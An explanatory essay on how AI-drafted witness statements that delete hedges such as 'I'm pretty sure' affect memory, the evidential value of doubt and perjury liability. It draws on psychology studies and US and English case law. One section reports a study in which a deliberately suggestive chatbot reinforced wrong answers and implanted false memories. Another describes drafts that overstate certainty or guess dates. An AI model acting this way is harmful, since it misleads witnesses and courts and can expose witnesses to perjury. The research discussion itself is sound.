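| No role, no memo | 59% | 20% | 21% | 69.3 |
| Printing company, no memo | 43% | 13% | 43% | 68.1 |
| Printing company, false memo | 29% | 51% | 20% | 77.6 |
| Flooring company, no memo | 66% | 13% | 21% | 69.4 |
| Flooring company, true memo | 78% | 15% | 7% | 85.5 |

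People in the printing role were about four times as likely to give the wrong answer if they had read the false memo. Wade found that both the role and the memo had statistically significant effects, and concluded that imagining a role was enough to alter people's memories. The figures for people without a memo support that conclusion less clearly. In each role, 13% of them gave the wrong answer, and the main difference between the roles was that people in the printing role more often said they did not remember. They may have been reluctant to give an answer that hurt their own side.

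The last two columns are the most relevant to lost hedges. In both roles, people who had read a memo, whether true or false, were less likely to say they did not remember and were more confident in their answers. Wade did not test these differences separately, so they are only suggestive. The memos also gave people an answer to the question, which is a much larger intervention than deleting "I'm pretty sure".

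The other key question was whether the printing company had agreed to pay a $20,000 surcharge. The company had not agreed, and the memos did not discuss the surcharge. Neither role nor memo had a reliable effect on the answers. But even without a misleading text, people in the control group were right only 38% of the time, little better than chance with three options, and their average confidence was 82 out of 100.

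### The reasoning in *Gestmin*

Mr Justice Leggatt argued in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013) that preparing a witness statement can change the memory the statement is supposed to record. The process often starts years after the events, when the witness may already have a stake in one version of them. A lawyer influences the wording, and the witness "refreshes" his memory with documents, which may include legal arguments and papers he never saw at the time. Months later, he rereads the finished statement before giving evidence. In Leggatt's view, the witness's memory relies increasingly on this material, whether true or false, and less on what he experienced.

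He concluded that judges in commercial cases should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should instead base their findings on documents and on known or probable facts. He thought cross-examination was still useful, partly because it subjects the documents to scrutiny and can reveal a witness's motives and working practices.

The experiments support Leggatt's account of how memory can change more strongly than they support his advice to judges. In Cochran's thesis, people's answers moved on average only a quarter of the way towards the false answer, and many did not move at all. Odinot's experiments showed that repeatedly recalling an event can also preserve memory. A statement that the witness first gave in full, in his own words, could therefore help him remember as well as mislead him.

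In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute between former partners over who had written a screenplay, the Court of Appeal limited the use of *Gestmin*. The trial judge had treated Leggatt's remarks as a warning against relying on witnesses' recollections at all. The Court of Appeal called this a serious error and held that *Gestmin* does not set a general rule for assessing evidence. Judges must consider all the evidence, including what witnesses remember, and give reasons for rejecting any of it.

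A bank usually has emails and minutes of its important meetings, but a worker who mentions faulty brakes to a manager in passing may have only his memory. In the forklift dispute, a judge who ignored recollections of conversations would in effect decide the case for the employer.

The ICC task force also resisted the conclusion that witness evidence is second best. It pointed out that witnesses often explain documents or technical matters, where the accuracy of their memory may not matter. It warned that measures to protect memory can be impractical and can sometimes make evidence less accurate.

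### Chatbots that question witnesses

An AI assistant may question a witness before it drafts anything, and how it asks can affect what the witness remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions, five of them misleading, from a language-model chatbot that reinforced their wrong answers. They formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the questions in a survey.

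This is an early result from one short video, and the researchers designed the interview to mislead. It shows what a suggestive chatbot can do, but not how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way. In a milder case, an assistant might ask "What did Tom say when you reported the defective brakes?", treating both Tom's presence and the defect as settled.

A chatbot can also help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, 90 adults watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a short account to a chatbot, a third gave one to an interviewer, and the rest gave none. An interviewer questioned everyone in depth a week later.

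| First account | Correct details a week later | Accuracy a week later |
|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| To an interviewer | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

ChatCharlie asked prepared questions and stored the answers, but it did not write a statement for people to read and sign. The study therefore shows the benefit of giving an early account, but not how a draft would have affected that benefit.

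The two chatbot studies are compatible because people in the ChatCharlie study had to retrieve the robbery from their own memories, whereas the misleading chatbot supplied false information and then endorsed it. It may therefore matter whether a witness recalls the event before or after seeing a draft. The ICC report recommends a complete account immediately after the event, partly because this is thought to help witnesses recognise later suggestions that conflict with what they saw. If the worker writes down everything he remembers before he sees a draft, he has a stronger memory and a written record to compare it with.

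### From altered facts to deleted hedges

The researchers in these experiments changed facts, supplied answers or gave people a reason to slant their accounts. None of them deleted only the hedges from a witness's account and then measured the witness's confidence. The idea that signing "Tom was present" could make the worker surer that Tom was there is therefore an inference from related findings.

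The closest parallel is a study by Merckelbach and colleagues (2011), which Cochran describes. Participants rated how often they experienced 90 psychological symptoms on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers raised two of each person's ratings by two points and asked the person to explain them. Sixty-three percent of participants accepted both false ratings, and a week later these people still rated the altered symptoms higher than the others. Much like deleting a hedge, the alteration changed how strongly people endorsed an answer but not what the answer was about. But rating one's own symptoms is a different task from judging whether a memory is accurate.

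There are also reasons to expect a small effect or none. "Tom was present" gives the worker no new evidence about Tom, and the worker may read it as formal language that everyone uses in statements. Being asked to swear to it might even make him think harder about whether he is sure.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could film an event, collect witnesses' accounts in their own words, and return the accounts to half the witnesses with only the hedges removed and to the other half with the spelling corrected and the hedges intact. Everyone would sign, then return after a week or a month to rate their confidence in each detail and say how sure they had been at the start. The researchers would need to analyse right and wrong details separately, as Gustafsson and colleagues did.

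The result would affect how much later questioning can correct an overconfident draft. If signing leaves the worker's confidence unchanged, he may answer "pretty sure" when a lawyer at a hearing asks how sure he is about Tom, and the court will learn of his doubt. But if signing makes him certain, he will sincerely answer that he has no doubt.

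## What expressed doubt is worth to a court

Omitting that the worker was only "pretty sure" about Tom deprives the court of useful evidence only if witnesses who express doubt are wrong more often than those who don't. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with lineups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a set of faces. Fewer studies cover people's accounts of events, which are closer to a witness statement.

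### Confidence and accuracy in lineups

Psychologists long advised courts that a witness's confidence has little to do with accuracy, and some courts acted on this. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors they could consider how certain a witness was of an identification. New Jersey later adopted a jury instruction that describes confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

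Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this advice treats a witness's confidence at the first lineup like the same witness's confidence at trial, which may have inflated by then. They also think it relies on the wrong statistic, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when confident witnesses are much more accurate than doubtful ones. In three older experiments that they reanalysed, the average correlation was 0.37, but the least confident choices were right 61.4% of the time and the most confident 97.0%.

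They then combined 15 studies in which people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 within five minutes of choosing someone from a lineup. They counted only choices of the suspect, because police already know that the other people in a lineup are innocent. Choices made with a confidence of 0 to 20 were right 63.7% of the time, and those made with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time. About half of the lineups contained the culprit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

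When Jennifer Thompson first saw Ronald Cotton's photograph in a lineup, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew. In 1985 she told a court, with no sign of doubt, that Cotton was the man who had raped her. He was in prison for over a decade before DNA evidence cleared him.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, 2018) describes a wider study of such cases by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who examined the trials of 161 people who were misidentified by witnesses and later cleared by DNA evidence. Every witness was confident at trial. Information about the witness's confidence at the first identification was available in 57% of the cases, and in all of those the witness had been unsure at best. Garrett's figures show that courts have convicted innocent people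 on the confident testimony of witnesses who were unsure at first. Because he looked only at wrongful convictions, the figures don't show how often a doubtful witness is right.

### Words of doubt in accounts of events

Wixted and colleagues think the same relationship holds when people describe an event. In an experiment they cite, Paulo, Albuquerque and Bull (2016) showed people a film of a simulated crime and let them recount it with few interruptions. Nobody asked the witnesses how sure they were, but some of their statements contained phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". Those statements were right much less often than the rest.

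Wixted and colleagues also reanalysed the confidence ratings of nine witnesses from Odinot and colleagues' study of a supermarket robbery. Details the witnesses rated 7 out of 7 were right more often than those they rated 3 or below.

| Evidence | Right when the witness was doubtful | Right when the witness was sure |
|---|---|---|
| Lineups, 15 studies (confidence 0–20 and 90–100) | 63.7% | 97.1% |
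| Supermarket robbery (ratings 1–3 and 7) | 61% | 85% |
| Filmed crime (with and without words of doubt) | 65% | 90% |

The last row is the most relevant to a draft that deletes hedges. Suppose a witness makes ten statements, hedges three of them, and is as accurate as the people in that experiment. On average, the seven unhedged statements will contain 0.7 errors and the three hedged ones 1.05, so 30% of the statements will contain 60% of the errors. A judge or opposing lawyer who can see the hedges knows which statements to check first. If a draft removes them, the errors remain, but all ten statements look equally certain.

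About two-thirds of the hedged statements were right, so doubt is no reason to leave a detail out. "I'm pretty sure" may also express less doubt than the "maybe" some of those witnesses used, and the worker could well be right about Tom.

Wixted and colleagues compare a witness's confidence to the odds that accompany a DNA result. A damaged sample may match the suspect but also match one person in four. The laboratory can still report the match reliably if it includes the odds. By the same comparison, changing "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" to "Tom was present" in a draft is like reporting the match without the odds.

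Witnesses can also express doubt by not answering. In an experiment by Evans and Fisher (2011), people who could say "I don't know" gave answers that were right 91% of the time. When people had to answer every question, the figure fell to 79%. An assistant that requires a date or a name before drafting a statement could therefore add errors even if it keeps every hedge.

### Pauses, fillers and hedges

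In *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy*, Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza (2018) looked for signs that a witness was struggling to remember. In two studies, people watched a simulated crime and described it honestly. They paused, hedged and used fillers such as "uh" more often in wrong statements than in right ones. Once the researchers accounted for these signs, the witnesses' own confidence ratings did not improve predictions of which statements were right.

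Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, repeated the work with 22 students who had watched a one-minute film of a stabbing. Hedges and pauses each helped predict errors again, but this time confidence ratings also improved the prediction. The published model implies that an answer without a hedge was right about 85% of the time, an answer with one hedge about 75%, and an answer with two about 61%.

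There were only 22 students, and they answered straight after the film. But in the larger experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues had half the participants write the event down four times. Hedges and pauses still predicted errors two weeks later, even among those who had done the writing, although they had become more confident in their wrong answers. A hedge can therefore be useful evidence even after a witness has told the story several times.

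A written statement normally leaves out pauses and sounds like "uh". Hedges are the main sign of effort in remembering that can survive on paper, so deleting them removes nearly all of this evidence. If the witness typed the account, there may have been no audible pauses at all.

Replacing a witness's own expression of doubt with a confidence rating could lose information, though a number may be easier to compare across witnesses. According to Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method on the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship*, experts once advised police to record a lineup witness's confidence in the witness's own words, but more recent advice favours a scale. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The Language of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, used machine learning to study the words witnesses use to express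 confidence, and found that they help predict whether a choice from a lineup is right.

### Where the link weakens

The value of a witness's expressed doubt depends on what has happened to their memory before anyone questions them. In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (2023), O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues showed 267 students 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery. The students then read three interview transcripts that misstated some details, such as the name of the bank. Finally, they answered questions with two choices each and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

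Each step up the confidence scale raised the odds of a right answer by about 63% for details that the transcripts had not misstated, but by only about 19% for misstated details, on which the students did little better than chance however sure they felt. In a second experiment, which used videos instead of transcripts, each step raised the odds by about 34% for misstated details and about 55% for the others. There, the students' answers about misstated details were clearly better than chance only when they chose the highest confidence rating.

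The false information therefore reduced the value of certainty more than the value of doubt. Students who were unsure about a misstated detail were often wrong, but so were many who felt sure. Unfair lineups have a similar effect. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, the suspect was the only person in the lineup with a distinctive feature such as a black eye, and even highly confident choices were right only about 66% of the time. They conclude that low confidence at a first lineup always signals a high risk of error, but high confidence signals accuracy only if the police ran the lineup properly.

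If the same is true of accounts, a hedge is useful evidence even when someone may have influenced the witness, but a flat statement deserves less trust in that situation. Deleting the hedge leaves the court with the less trustworthy kind of statement. The worker's first message to the assistant is also better evidence than anything he says after reading the draft, because the draft could introduce false details.

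Psychologists disagree about how often real witnesses' memories are still accurate when they are interviewed. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, 29 witnesses waited together and discussed what they had seen. Only 58% of the features they then reported matched the security footage. But in a study of eight assaults caught on camera, victims and bystanders were right about 96% of the details.

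*Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, a reply to Wixted and colleagues, objects that nobody knows how often interviewers depart from good practice, and that other influences may affect witnesses before any interview. *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness* also questions how police collect and assess confidence in real cases. *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory was Not the Problem*, the answer from Wixted and colleagues, points out that witnesses in the exoneration cases usually expressed low confidence at the first test, even though the procedures were often poor.

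The critics' objections apply mainly to confident witnesses. Neither side's argument gives a court a reason to ignore a witness who says she is unsure. The problem with telling jurors to disregard confidence altogether is that those who follow the instruction will also disregard doubt.

Evidence from a second test can still be reliable. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* reports two experiments in which almost 1,500 people saw the same lineup twice, one to five days apart. Highly confident choices were highly accurate both times. But the second lineup contained no new faces and no hint about whom to choose, and few witnesses who sign a statement months after an event have been so well protected from outside influence.

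### How jurors judge a tentative witness

A witness's doubt helps a court only if judges and jurors use it sensibly. In *Speech style and impression formation in a court setting* (Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr, 1978), 152 students heard or read testimony from a witness. The evidence was the same in every version, but in some the witness spoke in a style the paper calls "powerless", with many hedges, hesitations, intensifiers such as "very" and statements that sounded like questions. The students found the witness less credible, and liked the witness less, when the testimony was in this style than when it was more direct.

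The witness in the tentative version lost credibility because of how she or he spoke, since the facts had not changed. But the experiment combined several features of speech, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the hedges. A written statement with one "I'm pretty sure" is also very different from testimony full of hesitation. Deleting a single hedge may therefore gain a witness much less credibility than these results suggest.

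The advantage of sounding sure can also reverse when a witness turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses who were shown to have made a mistake. The mistake did more damage to witnesses who had been confident about the wrong detail than to those who had been unsure of it, and a less confident witness could end up seeming more credible than a more confident one. The researchers' explanation is that people judge how well a witness's confidence tracks the truth. A witness who was unsure of the detail she got wrong has shown that she knows the limits of her memory, so her firm statements deserve more trust.

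Suppose shift records show that Tom was at another site that day. If the statement reads "I'm pretty sure Tom was there", the worker was wrong about a detail he had marked as doubtful. He can still be firm that he told Dana about the brakes, and a judge has no special reason to disbelieve him. If it reads "Tom was present", he was wrong about something he swore to without reservation, and the employer's lawyer can use that mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the statement.

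A draft that drops the witness's hedge can hurt him even if Tom was there. The lawyer asks how sure he is, and he truthfully answers "pretty sure". The lawyer then reads out "Tom was present" and asks which is correct. He now appears to be retreating from his evidence under pressure, although he has been "pretty sure" since he first wrote to the assistant. His original message would show this, if he has kept it and the court allows him to rely on it.

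Both kinds of damage occur only if someone tests the statement. If the case settles, or a judge decides it on paper and the other side never checks the shift records, a flat statement keeps its advantage and does the witness no harm. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, the researchers told participants about the mistake. In a lawsuit the other side has to find it, and a draft with no hedges doesn't show them which details to check.

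### The case for deleting hedges

Some people hedge far more than others for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. The research behind Erickson and colleagues' experiment linked the tentative style to speakers with little social power. A labourer may remember a conversation as well as his manager does and still say "I think" in every second sentence because he usually talks to people who can overrule him. In some cultures a flat assertion to a person in authority sounds rude. Someone with limited English may say "maybe" because it is one of the few softening words they know, or "I think" while they look for the next word.

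If courts believe these witnesses less, the hedges make the outcome less accurate as well as less fair, because a judge discounts evidence that deserved full weight. If the opponent is a company, its managers are probably used to speaking with authority, and its lawyers will remove any "I think" from their affidavits. An AI assistant can do the same for a worker who can't afford a lawyer. A rule that made it preserve every hedge would leave the worker at a disadvantage, because the company's lawyers could still edit their witnesses' statements.

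This is a good argument for deleting hedges that express no doubt, such as the one in "I think I should mention that I've been there nine years". Keeping that hedge for the sake of accuracy would be perverse, because it would make the worker sound unsure how long he has worked there.

Deleting "I'm pretty sure" is not justified if the worker has a real doubt about Tom, because it would give him credibility that his memory does not support and harm whoever his evidence is used against. That may be a company with lawyers, but it could also be a colleague whom he accuses of tampering with the forklift or, in an application for a protective order, a former partner who has not yet had a chance to answer. Deletion is also risky for the worker, since a witness without a lawyer has nobody to warn him which sentences the other side will attack.

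Witnesses in the experiments hedged more when they were wrong than when they were right, so habit cannot explain all hedging. This link appeared even though the researchers counted every hedge, including any that were merely polite, and it might well be stronger without those. The experiments did not compare native speakers with people testifying in a second language, so a court should be more careful about reading doubt into the hedges of someone with limited English.

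Limited English can also hide doubt. A witness who doesn't know how to say "roughly" or "as far as I can remember" may say only "March". A drafter who copied that word exactly would overstate the witness's certainty without deleting anything.

### Telling habit from doubt

A hedge is less informative the more often a witness uses it without meaning it. Suppose a witness makes 100 statements, doubts 20 of them, and hedges all 20. If he hedges nothing else, every hedge marks a doubt. If he also hedges a quarter of the other 80 out of habit, he hedges 40 statements, and only half of his hedges mark a doubt. If he hedges everything, the court can't tell from his hedges which details he doubts.

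A listener can learn something about a speaker's habit of hedging from how he talks about things he can't seriously doubt, such as his job or his address. The worker's "I think" about the month means little if he also says "I think I work in the warehouse", and more if he states such facts without hedging. A drafter who sees only the sentences that matter to the case can't make this comparison, because it requires a fairly long account.

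Gustafsson and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it very difficult to judge whether someone else's memory was right. Instruction seems to help somewhat. A later paper by the same group, *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues* (2021), examined whether people can judge testimony by signs of effort, and the group has since reported that a method of this kind can improve people's judgments. But a listener who gets better at spotting errors on average may still misread a witness who hedges from politeness.

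Finding hedges takes care. In the 2019 experiment, two trained coders used a clear definition to mark hedges in written transcripts, and they agreed on the exact type and position of only 62% of them. Deciding which hedges express real doubt would be harder.

Software has the same problem. The lineup research by Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson suggests that a program can learn which expressions tend to accompany errors across many witnesses, but that doesn't establish what one particular worker means by "I think". A program trained mainly on the language of confident native speakers could also misclassify other groups' habits of speech as doubt, repeating the unfairness that deleting hedges was supposed to correct.

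In his message, the worker hedged the month, Dana's words and Tom's presence, but stated flatly that he had told Dana about the brakes. People remember what they said in a conversation better than what they heard, and they are poor at remembering dates, so he hedged the details that people usually remember least well. That looks more like doubt than habit, although three sentences are too few to be sure. The assistant could ask him, "How sure are you that Tom was there?" If he answers that he is certain and just talks that way, the draft can say "Tom was present" without misleading anyone.

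## How certain a witness must be, and when overstated certainty is a false statement

Even if the worker doubts that Tom was there, he may have a legal reason to let the assistant delete "I'm pretty sure". American courts sometimes disregard an affidavit because a key sentence begins with "I believe", and a lawyer who has lost evidence that way will distrust similar phrases. But a witness who swears without qualification to something he doubts may be making a false statement. The rules of evidence govern how certain he must be, and the law of perjury and contempt governs when he has overstated his certainty.

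### Why drafters delete "I believe"

Courts have long held that belief does not meet the personal-knowledge standard that Federal Civil Rule 56(c)(4) sets for affidavits at summary judgment. In *Jameson v. Jameson* (1949), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that "belief, no matter how sincere, is not equivalent to knowledge." The Eleventh Circuit held in *Pace v. Capobianco* (2002), a lawsuit over a police shooting, that a witness who swears only that he "believes" a fact does not create a factual dispute for a jury. This is true even if he states elsewhere in the affidavit that everything in it comes from personal knowledge.

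Deleting every "I believe" and "I think" from an affidavit, as a cautious drafter might, can't give a witness knowledge he lacks. If he never saw or heard what he describes, the deletion only hides that defect. A witness who did see or hear it may have had personal knowledge all along, despite his doubts.

Federal Rule of Evidence 602, as worded in Indiana University's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, lets a witness testify to a matter at trial only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that he has personal knowledge of it. His own testimony can supply that evidence. According to the official note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 602*, personal knowledge is not absolute and may consist of "what the witness thinks he knows from personal perception". A witness who thinks he saw Tom can meet that standard.

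### Unsure perception and belief without perception

The case that lawyers often cite for this point arose after John Stowe borrowed $200,000 from an Air Force base credit union in South Carolina, secured on land that he bought the same day for $72,000. He defaulted, and the credit union claimed on a bond that insured it against employees who failed to do their jobs properly. If the credit union's general manager, Jack Montgomery, had known the purchase price, that would have been strong evidence of negligence.

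Stowe testified in a deposition that Montgomery knew the purchase price, or at least the approximate price, through Stowe's lawyer. "I know he was aware of the purchase price," he said. When asked whether he had discussed the price with Montgomery himself, Stowe said that it was very possible but he didn't recall. On cross-examination he agreed that he was assuming his lawyer had told Montgomery. The lawyer testified that, as far as he could recall, he had told nobody at the credit union.

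The Fourth Circuit's *Federal Credit Union v. Cumis Insurance Society Inc* (1982) upheld the trial judge's decision to admit this testimony. According to the majority, a witness's knowledge need not be "positive or rise to the level of absolute certainty". A judge should exclude the testimony only if the witness could not have perceived what he describes, and any remaining doubt affects how much weight the jury gives it. The majority admitted the question was close. Judge Chapman dissented because Stowe had testified to a mistaken assumption.

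Chapman's objection seems right about the lawyer. Stowe had not seen or heard his lawyer tell Montgomery anything, so his testimony on that point was only belief. But the majority's general rule does not depend on how it was applied here, and other courts have adopted it. A federal court in Kansas, in an order published by Justia, repeated it in two almost identical phrases when one side wanted to stop a driver from speculating about whether he had permission to use a car. The driver had admitted that he did not remember.

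A flat statement can also conceal what it is based on. Stowe first answered, "I know he was aware", and only further questions in the deposition revealed that he was relying on an assumption.

According to an evidence treatise on vLex, firsthand knowledge can come through any of the senses, and phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not positive" are no reason to exclude testimony if the witness had a chance to observe the event and formed some impression of it. Whether "I believe Tom was there" is acceptable therefore depends on why the witness believes it.

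| Why the worker believes Tom was there | Does he have personal knowledge of it? |
|---|---|
| He remembers seeing Tom, but might be thinking of another day | Yes, and his doubt affects the weight of the evidence |
| He heard a voice behind him that he took to be Tom's | Yes, of the voice, and he can explain why he thought it was Tom's |
| Tom usually worked that shift | No, though he can describe Tom's usual shifts |
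| Dana told him afterwards | No |
| He doesn't remember, but the draft names Tom | No |

Some inferences are admissible too. Under Rule 701, an ordinary witness can give an opinion if it is rationally based on what he perceived and helps the court. The worker could testify that Dana seemed distracted, for instance, because he was watching her.

A drafter can usually avoid the problem in *Pace* by stating what the witness perceived and attaching the doubt to it: "I remember seeing Tom next to the forklift. I am fairly sure, but not certain, that this was during the same conversation." A judge can see that the worker is reporting a memory. "I believe Tom was present" could equally be a guess, and "Tom was present" leaves out both the doubt and its source.

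### What perjury and contempt require

Whether a witness has committed perjury often depends on small differences in the wording of the law. Some provisions punish a witness only if he knew his statement was false. Others also cover a witness who did not believe it was true, which can include someone who had no idea either way.

| Provision | State of mind | Must the statement be false? |
|---|---|---|
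| 18 U.S.C. § 1621, the general federal perjury statute | He willfully states what he "does not believe to be true" | The text does not expressly require it, and authorities conflict |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1623, for federal court and grand jury proceedings | He knows that it is false | Yes |
| Perjury Act 1911, section 1, for sworn evidence in England and Wales | He knows that it is false or does not believe it to be true | The text does not expressly require it |
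| Civil Procedure Rule 32.14, for English documents with a statement of truth | He has no honest belief in its truth | Yes |
| California Penal Code sections 118 and 125 | He knows that it is false, or makes an unqualified statement of what he does not know to be true | Not always |

Both federal statutes cover declarations under penalty of perjury as well as sworn testimony. In England, a false affidavit can lead to prosecution under the 1911 Act, while a false unsworn witness statement can be contempt of court under rule 32.14. Contempt can lead to prison, and whoever alleges it has to prove it to the criminal standard.

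All the perjury statutes in the table also require the statement to be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the decision. In California, the jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) defines information in court proceedings as material if it would probably influence the outcome, whether or not it actually does. The witness doesn't have to know it is material. The month of the brake report could be immaterial if both sides agree the conversation happened in early spring. It becomes material if Dana was on leave for all of March, or if the forklift injured someone on 1 April.

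A detail can also be material because it makes the rest of a story more convincing. In an 1898 case, California's Supreme Court treated a witness's identification of a photograph as material for this reason, even though the main question was whether he had believed a forged deed was genuine. False precision could have the same effect in the worker's statement, since "in March" may suggest a clearer memory of the whole conversation than "around March".

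Not every state requires a false statement to be material for it to be perjury. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *OUJI-CR 3-18*, a jury instruction with older committee comments, treats materiality as relevant only to sentencing. An Alaska criminal law textbook on Pressbooks describes perjury in that state as a false sworn statement that need not be material.

The worker's intent matters most. Under the California jury instruction, he is guilty of perjury only if he willfully stated as true something he knew was false and intended to testify falsely. He is not guilty if he believed the statement, even if he was mistaken. The jury also can't find the statement false on one witness's word alone, unless the worker's own testimony establishes that it was false. If Dana denies the March conversation, the prosecution would still need other evidence, such as her leave records.

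### California's rule on unqualified statements

Section 125 of the California Penal Code comes closest to making a deleted hedge a crime. As published in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, it treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to stating something one knows to be false.

Taken literally, the section would make many honest errors perjury. Nobody can know that a conversation happened in March if it happened in February, so any witness who swore to the wrong month without a hedge would have stated something he did not know to be true. A California trial judge gave a jury almost exactly this explanation in the 1890s.

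Carl Von Tiedeman was on trial for trying to register a forged deed. He claimed that a woman had deceived him by posing as the landowner, Harriet Christy. Counsel referred to a photograph and asked whether it showed the same Mrs Christy he had met on 16 February. "Certainly," he replied. Prosecutors charged him with perjury for that answer, arguing that the photograph was of someone else.

The trial judge told the jury that there was "a vast difference" between a witness who says he thinks something is so and one who says positively that it is so. A witness who says he thinks so commits no perjury if he does think so. But the judge said that a witness who speaks positively claims to know it, and nobody can know what is not true. Saying "certainly" was therefore perjury if the photograph was of another woman.

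In *People v. Von Tiedeman*, Justice Garoutte reversed a perjury conviction because the jury instruction had removed criminal intent from the crime. He gave the example of a witness who swears without qualification that John Smith was at a certain place on Saturday night, but who in fact saw Smith on Sunday, or saw John Jones on Saturday. If the witness honestly believed what he said, he has not committed perjury.

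Garoutte held that a witness still breaks section 125 by making a flat statement "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true", while intending the court to take it as fact. The witness is guilty even if the statement is true, because he lied about having any knowledge of the matter.

This decision protects the worker if he honestly believes the conversation was in March. The decision is less clear about a worker who thinks March is likely but knows he could be wrong. He is conscious that he doesn't know the month, which fits Garoutte's test. But Garoutte also describes the guilty witness as someone who knows he knows nothing about the matter, and the worker knows something. The modern jury instruction does not resolve this. It requires acquittal if the defendant "actually believed" his statement, but does not specify how firmly he must have believed it.

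Justice Fourt (1959), in *People v. Bass*, applied section 125 to a much less sympathetic defendant. Ralph Bass, on trial for possessing narcotics, had testified that a Dr McCowan gave him the drugs and a sort of prescription after an operation on his finger. McCowan had never seen Bass before the preliminary hearing in the narcotics case, and the handwriting on the prescription form was not McCowan's. At his perjury trial, Bass claimed he had been drunk at the time and had based his testimony on the form.

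Fourt upheld the conviction. He wrote that Bass had, at the very least, spoken "rashly and recklessly about a matter which he did not know to be true", and that this might well be perjury in the circumstances. That goes further than *Von Tiedeman*, where Garoutte quoted a treatise that excuses a reckless witness who does not believe he is swearing falsely. But Fourt also thought that Bass had been determined to deceive the court, so the result did not depend on his remark about recklessness.

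Bass's excuse may become more common with AI drafts. A witness who gives "March 2024" because it appears in the draft is relying on a document for something he should know himself. Unlike Bass, he may honestly think that the document reflects what he said. That defence is much weaker if he realises that the assistant guessed the year and still has no idea whether the guess is right.

### How other courts treat a witness who is unsure

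The idea behind section 125 is much older than California. In *Yim v. Barr*, Judge Ikuta (2020) traced it to an English case in which the Star Chamber sentenced two witnesses who had sworn to the value of goods without knowing what they were worth. The early commentator William Hawkins explained that such testimony persuades a court to rely on something "which any stranger might make as well as he".

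In *Yim*, Raul Borba-Cardoso, a permanent resident, faced removal from the United States because of a California perjury conviction. He argued that section 125 made the state's crime broader than ordinary perjury, since it could punish a true statement. Ikuta disagreed because, in her view, ordinary perjury and the federal statute both already cover a statement by someone who is "entirely ignorant" of whether it is true.

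"Entirely ignorant" describes the witnesses who had no idea what the goods were worth, but it is a poor description of the worker, who was present for the conversation and has some memory of the season. The older decisions that Ikuta cites differ on how much a witness must know. A Kansas court expected a person who swears to a fact to have "some reasonably reliable information" about it, which the worker arguably has. A Texas court reasoned that a witness who testifies to something "declares that he knows the truth of what he states", so if he is conscious that he doesn't know it, he means to swear falsely. This is close to a criminal-law version of the philosophers' knowledge norm of assertion.

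Several states have their own versions of section 125, and the differences could matter to a witness with partial doubts. Idaho Legislature's *18-5408. Unqualified statement of unknown fact* repeats California's wording, and Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9A.72.080 Statement of what one does not know to be true* (2023) is almost the same. Louisiana's version, in FindLaw's *Louisiana Revised Statutes Tit. 14, § 123. Perjury*, covers what the witness "does not know or definitely believe to be true". That wording protects a sincere but mistaken witness without relying on a court's interpretation, but "definitely" could exclude someone who is only pretty sure from that protection.

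Nevada has a separate provision for written declarations, reproduced in Public.Law's *NRS 199.145*. One part covers willful and false statements on material points. The other covers anyone who willfully states something without qualification when he does not know whether it is true. This second part does not mention falsity or materiality, so on its face it could apply to a worker who knowingly changes "around March" to "in March", even if March turns out to be right.

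Oregon's courts have rejected this approach. A man named Park was convicted of criminally negligent homicide with a motor vehicle in 1983. Police cited him for drunk driving in 1990, and he applied for a diversion programme open only to people without such a conviction in the previous ten years. He swore in an affidavit that he had none. At his perjury trial, his lawyer testified that he had told her about the conviction but was unsure when it had happened.

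In *State v. Park*, Judge Warren (1993) held that swearing to a fact while unsure of it is not perjury in Oregon, as the state had argued, because the statute requires the witness to know that his statement is false. The bill had also covered witnesses with "reason to know", but lawmakers removed those words because they did not want to criminalise negligence. Warren also rejected the argument that Park had misrepresented his own state of mind by sounding sure. Oregon's definition for statements about belief, quoted in an earlier case (Oregon Court of Appeals, 1976), applies only if the statement clearly concerns the speaker's state of mind.

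Park still lost his appeal. The prosecution's evidence allowed the trial judge to infer that Park knew the affidavit was false, and the appeal court did not have to accept his lawyer's account of his doubts. The trial judge had found that Park was unsure of the date, but Park had not argued that this contradicted the verdict. A witness who was honestly unsure can therefore be innocent in law but have trouble proving it.

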